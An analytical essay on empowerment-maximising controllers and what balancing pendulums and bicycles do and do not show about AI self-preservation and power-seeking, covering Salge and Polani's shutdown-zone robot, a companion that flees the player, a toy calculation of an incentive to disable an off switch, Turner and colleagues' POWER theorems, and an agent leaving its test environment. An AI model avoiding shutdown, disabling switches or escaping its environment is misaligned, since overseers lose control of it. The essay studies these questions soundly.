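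A controller cannot pursue some goals because it cannot detect them. Jung and colleagues use the term "gateway" for a place that opens up new possibilities. In their example, a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to collect a passenger at one of four places and take them to another. With a horizon of three actions, they found higher empowerment at the passenger's location and up to two steps away. From these positions, the taxi can pick up the passenger within three actions, which adds an outcome that is impossible elsewhere. Once the passenger is on board, the destination gains empowerment in the same way.

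The places that stand out are the ones a taxi driver would need to visit, although nobody wrote a reward for visiting them. But from three or more steps away, the passenger makes no difference to the taxi's empowerment, so a greedy controller has nothing to guide it there. The result also depends partly on how the simulation starts the next trial. After a delivery, the program moves the taxi to the centre and creates a new passenger, and Jung and colleagues say that this jump gives the destination a larger relative gain in empowerment.

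A longer horizon would let the taxi detect the passenger from further away. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that a long enough horizon could also explain why an agent pursues specific targets. A predator loses energy and options in the short term when it chases prey, but if it catches and eats the prey, it lives and can act for longer. This explanation works when some states permanently reduce what the agent can do, as starvation does. In a maze where the agent can always go back, lengthening the horizon would eventually make every square equally good.

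Jung and colleagues say the natural goal and the empowerment maximum coincide in their experiments because these are survival-type tasks. This explanation is convincing for the bicycle but not for the single pendulum, which can always swing up again. The pendulum's empowerment is highest when it is upright because gravity amplifies small pushes there, which has no necessary connection with survival.

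### How the choice of machines affects the argument

Control engineers use pendulums and bicycles as test problems because they want these machines to balance and balancing them is difficult. The difficulty comes from an unstable equilibrium that the motor can still control, and such equilibria also tend to have high empowerment. Machines selected this way will show close agreement between the states people want and the states with high empowerment, even if the two rarely agree in other systems.

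An overhead crane shows how easily the agreement can fail. If its load hangs from a rigid rod, the crane follows the same kind of equations as a cart-pole, with the trolley as the cart. The operator wants the load to hang still, but an empowerment-maximising controller that behaved as it did in the cart-pole swing-up would try to balance the load above the trolley, which would count as an accident on a building site even though it is a success in the laboratory.

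How researchers measure success reinforces the selection. Shah and Tiomkin say they focus on useful behaviour such as self-righting, and they score every method by how high the machine raises its tip or head. For learned methods that produce several skills, they pick the one with the greatest average height. These choices suit a study of self-righting, but they cannot show whether such objectives usually lead to states that people want.

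Systems without an obvious balancing task produce less impressive behaviour. Shah and Tiomkin studied a ball in a box, which has no unstable equilibrium and where each collision with a wall halves the ball's speed. Their objective, controllable information production, kept the ball away from the walls, while random actions spread it evenly through the box. The hopper's crouch, which Chung and colleagues had not expected, is another case in which the preferred state differed from the obvious one.

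The selection problem weakens the claim that a system's dynamics contain its natural goal, but it doesn't weaken the link between the dynamics and the preferred state. The crouch supports that link, since the researchers could hardly have built in a result that surprised them. To test whether the dynamics contain a natural goal, researchers would need to choose machines without regard to balancing, write down the state that people want from each, and only then compute empowerment.

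### Three senses of having a goal

Someone who calls balancing a goal might mean only that the behaviour looks goal-directed, without implying anything about how the controller works. An observer can predict the pendulum's next swing by assuming that it is trying to get upright, and this assumption also explains why the motor sometimes pushes away from the top. Jung and colleagues use "goal" in this sense, and the successful runs support that use.

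In a stronger sense, a machine has a goal if it returns to a state after a disturbance. Philosophers of goal-directed systems often look for persistence (correcting for disturbances) and plasticity (reaching the same end by different routes). Klyubin and colleagues make a similar claim when they call the cart-pole's balancing homeostatic. The bicycle trials are the best evidence for this kind of goal, because the controller recovered from many combinations of lean and roll rate. The evidence is narrower for the single pendulum and inconsistent for the double pendulum.

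Persistence and plasticity are weak tests for a goal, though. A marble returns to the bottom of a bowl from any side, and a hanging pendulum with friction comes to rest after any push, but few people would say that either has a goal. Neither needs a controller to do this, whereas an upright pendulum falls when its controller is switched off, so its balance depends on active correction.

Another test is to change what the actions do, for example by reversing the motor's wiring so that a command to push left pushes right. A greedy controller chooses actions by their predicted results, so it would reverse its commands once its model included the change. With the old model, it would push the wrong way and fail. The learning agent of Jung and colleagues retrains its model every ten steps, so it might discover the change by itself, though they did not try this. Unlike a marble, a controller that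 passes this test is selecting actions for their consequences.

In the strongest sense, the system represents the goal, as a thermostat's dial setting represents a temperature. Salge and colleagues distinguish an organism that behaves as if it maximised empowerment from one that computes it, and they note that this is easy to check for an artificial agent. The greedy controllers compute empowerment. They represent a quantity to increase and the states that the next actions would lead to, but they don't represent upright as the state to reach.

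If someone altered the machine so that another posture had the highest empowerment, a controller with upright as its set point would keep steering towards upright. A greedy empowerment controller with an accurate model would prefer the new posture without any change to its objective. Upright is therefore a result of pursuing empowerment on a particular machine, and the experiments give no reason to think that these controllers represent it as a goal. The acrobot's balance action is again the exception, because the designers wrote the handstand into its formula.

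Trained policies, such as those of Karl and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, are harder to classify. After training, the policy network chooses actions without computing empowerment. If someone altered the machine, the network would keep its old responses until it was retrained. The network may encode the upright position as a target, or it may contain only responses that happen to lead there. Both would produce the same swing-up, so distinguishing them would require examining the network itself.

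## What the cases can and cannot show about safety-relevant behaviour

In the simulation, a controller that only maximises empowerment keeps a bicycle from falling, and a fallen bicycle no longer responds to its rider. Someone who worries about advanced AI might conclude from this that a capable AI system would also avoid shutdown, or gather resources and influence, to keep its options open.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, draw part of this inference. They cite the pendulum, the double pendulum and the bicycle, then propose that maximising a robot's own empowerment "acts to some extent as a surrogate for a drive toward self-preservation". They see this as a benefit because a robot that keeps itself in working order is a better tool. They would combine this drive with a second one, to protect the empowerment of the people around the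 robot.

Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) introduces an interview with Salge by remarking that empowerment might sound like a recipe for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom fears, powerful autonomous systems that pursue only their own interests. Neither source treats a balancing bicycle as evidence that capable AI systems would resist shutdown. A limited search found nobody who makes that argument, though someone may have.

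### A robot that a person can switch off

Salge and Polani also simulated a robot moving among obstacles near a person, which is closer to the safety question than a bicycle is. A safety mechanism turns the robot off whenever it comes within a fixed distance of the person. To compute the robot's empowerment at each position, the program predicts where the person might go in the next three steps, using 2,000 random paths.

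The robot's empowerment is zero inside the shutdown distance and reduced just outside it, because the person might step closer. A robot that moved towards higher empowerment would therefore keep away from the person. If the program models the person as heading in a particular direction, the low-empowerment zone shifts that way, and the robot has more empowerment close behind the person.

Salge and Polani also mapped how much the person's movements could influence the robot's position. This influence is highest in a ring at the shutdown distance, where the person can choose whether to stop the robot. The robot's own empowerment begins to drop there too. They explain that control over a shared variable is limited, so if one agent controls it fully, the other has none. A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would therefore have a reason to reduce a person's control over it. However,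 the evidence consists of maps of empowerment values, and the designers placed the shutdown zone themselves.

Guckelsberger and colleagues built a companion character that maximised empowerment in a dungeon game, where the player could kill it with an arrow. The companion avoided the player's line of fire because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting it. The designers had not planned this behaviour. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the companion was "very afraid of you" and that this had surprised the researchers at first.

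They solved the problem by changing the companion's model of the player. The new model assumed that the player would never take an action that left the companion with no empowerment, and the companion became less inclined to flee. Its objective stayed the same, so the avoidance had depended on its predictions about the player. This is better evidence than the bicycle case for unintended self-protection against a person, but the game is small and the companion looks only a few steps ahead.

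### What the step from bicycles to AI systems requires

A result about bicycles carries over to another system only if the conditions that produced it also hold there.

| Condition | The simulated bicycle | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises empowerment, or something that rises and falls with it | The designers programmed this | Depends on its objective and on what it learned in training |
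| Its model shows shutdown as a loss of options within its horizon | A fall is an absorbing state, and the horizon is 0.6 or 2.4 seconds | Depends on whether it predicts shutdown, and how far ahead |
| Its actions can affect whether shutdown happens | Steering and shifting weight can prevent a fall | Depends on what its operators let it do |

Jung and colleagues built all these conditions into the bicycle simulation, so avoiding a fall is nearly guaranteed wherever recovery is physically possible. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the conditions hold, but not how often AI systems would meet them.

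A simple calculation, which is not in the cited papers, shows how strong the incentive can be when all the conditions hold. Suppose a machine can bring about m distinguishable outcomes within its horizon. With probability q, an operator switches it off before any of its actions takes effect, and being off looks different from every other outcome. Information theorists call this an erasure channel, and its capacity is

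C = (1 − q) ln m.

With 125 outcomes and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, the machine's empowerment is about 4.35 nats. Disabling the switch raises this to ln 125, or 4.83 nats. A greedy controller would disable the switch even if doing so eliminated more than a third of the outcomes, leaving only 78, because ln 78 is still slightly above 4.35.

The incentive disappears if any of the conditions fails. If the operator acts only after the end of the horizon, the calculated empowerment is ln 125 whether the switch works or not. If no available action changes q, the controller gains nothing by trying to avoid shutdown.

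The companion in the dungeon game shows how much the horizon matters. In some versions it also protected the player's empowerment, but it was indifferent when a player with 10 health points lost the first eight or nine, because within two or three steps a wounded player could do as much as a healthy one. Salge said that the companion would occasionally shoot the player. The researchers fixed this by making injuries reduce what the player could do, though Salge said a longer horizon could also have solved it.

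A switch that the machine can press itself has a different effect, because being off becomes one more outcome it can choose. This raises the number of outcomes from 125 to 126. Salge and Polani give a similar example, in which an agent prefers a place from which it could jump off a cliff, although it never jumps. If its movements are unreliable, it stays slightly back from the edge. An empowerment-maximising machine would therefore prefer controlling its own off switch to having no switch.

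The single pendulum has no off state, so its swing-up is not self-preservation. It might count as power-seeking, but the controller gains influence only over the rod's angle and speed, and nobody else loses anything.

### Options as an end and as a means

Most arguments that AI systems might resist shutdown rely on instrumental convergence, a thesis Bostrom stated in 2012. It holds that agents with many different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. These arguments do not assume that AI systems value options for their own sake.

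Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give an example from Atari games, where avoiding death helps an agent whether its goal is to finish the game or only to see new things. They also cite a scenario from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an agent that has to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the planet into computing equipment. The equipment is useful to the agent only for finding the proof.

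An empowerment-maximising controller has no further purpose for its options. Its behaviour can look the same as that of an agent pursuing some other goal, except when giving up options would serve that goal. For example, a cyclist who stays upright in order to deliver a parcel will get off at the right address, but an empowerment-maximising rider will keep balancing because it has no reason to give up its influence over the bicycle.

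The difference also affects what a designer could do about unwanted behaviour. If an objective includes an empowerment term, the designer can remove that term or reduce its weight. An agent that preserves itself as a means to another goal has no such term in its objective, so the designer would have to change the goal, the agent's abilities or its surroundings.

The balancing experiments do not test instrumental convergence, because they give every controller the same final objective. Researchers could test it with the bicycle by training riders on many unrelated goals, such as reaching different places or tracing different patterns, without penalising falls. The share of riders that learned to stay upright would show how widely useful balance is. Researchers would still need to choose the goals fairly, since the result would depend on them.

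### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner and colleagues give the vague word "power" a formal definition using Markov decision processes, which describe a world by its states, the actions available and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less.

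Their measure, POWER, is the average reward that an optimal agent could obtain from a state s if its reward function were drawn from some distribution:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*_R(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward any policy can obtain from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front converts the total into a weighted average reward per step.

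For example, suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and that the agent can go from s to any of k states and stay there. The best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward, so POWER is the expected value of the largest of k random numbers, which is k/(k + 1). If the world is deterministic and the agent senses which state it reaches, the exact empowerment of s is ln k.

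| States within reach, k | Empowerment, ln k (nats) | POWER, k/(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

Both measures rise with the number of options in this example, but POWER levels off. An agent that can already choose among 100 states probably has a very good one available, so another 100 wouldn't help it much. Empowerment rises by 0.69 nats whenever the number of outcomes doubles.

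Empowerment needs no rewards but depends on what the agent senses, whereas POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible reward function rewarded being shut down, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER, and an agent that sought POWER would go there.

Turner and colleagues think POWER is better suited to these problems. They object that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon, and give an example in which its value depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd, so it never converges as the horizon grows. They also compare two worlds in which an agent can reach the same final states. In one, the agent can choose an intermediate state and a final state independently, while in the other the first choice restricts the second. Empowerment is the same in both because it measures only the agent's influence over the final state. They acknowledge that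 measuring influence over whole paths could fix this.

### How the pendulum and the bicycle differ on this measure

At short horizons, a pendulum's empowerment is highest when it is upright, but for a patient agent (γ close to 1), being upright gives hardly more POWER than hanging. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. The same reasoning, extended here to states that can reach each other within n steps, gives a limit of (1 − γⁿ) times that range.

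Suppose that a pendulum needs at most 13 seconds, or 65 steps of 0.2 seconds, to get from hanging to upright or back. With γ = 0.999, the POWER of the two positions can differ by no more than about 6 per cent of the reward range, and with γ = 0.9999 by less than 1 per cent. A hanging pendulum therefore has at most slightly less POWER than an upright one, because it can always swing up again. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states, so one would first have to divide the pendulum's angles and speeds into a fine grid.

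A fallen bicycle cannot get up, so its POWER stays low however patient the agent is. On the table's scale, its POWER would be 0.5, like that of any state the agent can't leave. The bicycle therefore fits the usual worry about shutdown much better than the pendulum does, because falling is an irreversible loss. The pendulum's swing-up is more striking, but it depends on a short horizon, and a far-sighted agent with some other goal might have no reason to do it.

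### What the theorems about power-seeking assume

Turner and colleagues prove which actions in a given world are optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent must go left or right, and the states on the right include a copy of all those on the left, plus others. For every reward function that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching states produces another that makes right better. Going right is therefore optimal for at least half of the ways to rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states.

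In this framework, shutdown is usually a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent maximises average reward over unlimited time and can end up in any of ten such states, including shutdown. If ten different rewards are assigned to these states at random, shutdown has a one in ten chance of receiving the highest, and otherwise the optimal policy avoids it. Turner and colleagues make the same argument about Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour staying alive even though few resemble the game's score.

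The result covers agents that follow an optimal policy in a fully observable world with finitely many states. The world must also have certain symmetries, which irregular randomness can break. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but say that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power.

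One objection is that "most" in the theorems gives equal weight to every rearrangement of a reward function, while designers choose reward functions for a purpose. Someone who wants a machine to switch itself off after finishing a job can reward that. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems cannot settle how hard it is, because that depends on which reward functions people write and what systems learn from them.

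The assumption of optimality also matters when an agent doesn't know what its options are. Few people would say that someone has the power to win a lottery just because choosing the right ticket would win it. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which one branch has more final states than the other, but reaching two of the larger branch's states requires finding a single correct action among an astronomical number. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost never find these actions, so the branch with fewer final states gives it more usable power. They propose a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows.

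Optimal agents do not always seek power. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, the expected highest of three random rewards. The other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, the expected highest of two, and both of its final states can also be reached through the first action. With a discount factor close to 1, the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the second is better whenever one of the two shared states has the highest reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats this counterexample to the idea that optimal agents seek power by definition.

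Some researchers, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, have argued that fears of power-seeking AI come from attributing human instincts to machines. Turner and colleagues answer that their result depends only on the structure of the environment and needs no such instincts. This is a good reply to the claim that power-seeking requires a human-like drive, but it doesn't show that actual systems are close enough to optimal for the theorems to apply. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they say nobody has yet formally described when this would happen, and they do not claim to have shown that power-seeking agents would take power from people.

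### What the balancing experiments establish, and what they leave out

The experiments show that a machine can act to preserve itself without being instructed to. Salge and Polani emphasise that an empowerment-maximising agent needs no separate penalty for death. An agent that is switched off has zero empowerment, the lowest possible value, so the objective ranks being switched off below every state in which the agent has some influence. A designer could build in such a ranking without noticing, as the frightened companion in the dungeon game shows.

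The bicycle is a weak example of this because its designers coded the fall. Chung and colleagues' one-legged hopper is a better example because it rose from a fallen position into a crouch without an objective for recovery. However, such behaviour is not reliable, since the pendulums failed frequently in the repeated runs of 2026.

None of the balancing simulations contains another agent, so they cannot show whether an empowerment-maximising system would take control away from people, which is the main worry about power-seeking. Work with two agents suggests that the consequences depend on whose empowerment the machine maximises or minimises. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which minimising a player's empowerment produced hostile characters, and others in which maximising a person's empowerment produced helpful behaviour.

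The simulations also lack an overseer. Gravity acts on a bicycle in the same way however the rider responds, but an operator who notices that a machine resists shutdown can try something else. To keep running, the machine would have to predict a person who was also predicting it. Salge and Polani note that an agent maximising empowerment tends to avoid unpredictable agents, because they reduce its control over what it senses. A predictable person would have the same effect if the agent modelled them poorly. But the agent could gain from staying near someone who repaired it, if the benefit came within its horizon.

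The designers of every experiment, including those that trained neural networks, chose empowerment as the objective. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a system trained for another purpose, such as answering questions or writing software, would come to value options for their own sake.

The bicycle and the double pendulum have only four state variables each, and the controller has an accurate model of how they change. The learning experiments include robots with many more variables, but none of the experiments includes an operator who might switch the robot off. An AI system in ordinary use would have to recognise from incomplete information that someone might shut it down. Salge told Quanta Magazine in 2017 that the combined human and robot method had not yet been used on real robots mainly because empowerment is hard to compute far ahead in a rich environment. A system could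 behave as if it maximised empowerment without computing it, but the balancing experiments provide no evidence that any does.

### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured a related quantity in agents based on language models, which are programs trained to predict and produce text. The agents played text versions of small games, browsed websites and used software tools. Their prompts contained tasks to complete and no instruction to maximise empowerment.

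Song and colleagues call their quantity effective empowerment:

E(π) = average over states s of I(A; S* | s).

Here π is the agent's policy, A is its next action and S* is the state a random number of steps later. The formula uses the actions that the agent actually takes, whereas empowerment maximises over action distributions. It therefore measures the influence the agent exerts rather than the most it could exert. A controller that always makes the same move when a pendulum is upright would have zero effective empowerment there, although upright is the position with the highest empowerment. The language-model agents pursued many different goals, so their actions varied even when they started from the same state.

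The estimation method converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. Neural networks then score how well a later observation fits the present one, once with knowledge of the agent's action and once without it. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. In a 5 × 5 grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the exact values can be calculated, the estimates ranked states much as the exact values did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

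Effective empowerment tended to be higher in agents that performed their tasks better. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, both performance and effective empowerment fell, the latter from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. They also compared four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on copies of real websites. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with reward on three of the four kinds of website (0.83 to 0.94), but not on the shopping site. The correlation across all the website results was only 0.39.

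The experiment closest to power-seeking used the administration pages of an online shop. The agent had to find a username and password and log in before it could start its task. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o without memory and GPT-4o-mini failed. Typing valid login details had an average effective empowerment of 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones had −0.094. (True mutual information cannot be negative, so the minus sign reflects estimation error.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames alone.

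The measure thus identified a moment when an agent gained access to much more of its environment, although nobody had labelled logging in as important. But the agents needed this access for their assigned task, and the prompt in the paper's appendix gives the address of a page with the login details. The result therefore shows agents gaining influence as a means to that task. It is not evidence that they sought access for its own sake or beyond what the task required, and Song and colleagues say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking.

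Two failures show how hard the measure would be to use as an alarm. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 43 of 106 runs, mostly for the real Reddit, and its effective empowerment was high although it performed poorly. Song and colleagues treat this as a distortion because the outside pages had nothing to do with the task. For safety monitoring, however, an agent leaving its test environment is worth detecting. In a simulated customer-service job for a retailer, smaller models scored higher than larger ones, but only because they invented many invalid commands and received varied error messages, so a monitor based on this measure would have flagged their mistakes as influence.

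Experiments that give language models a chance to avoid being shut down are a different kind of evidence, because they show what trained models do without assuming that the models maximise empowerment.
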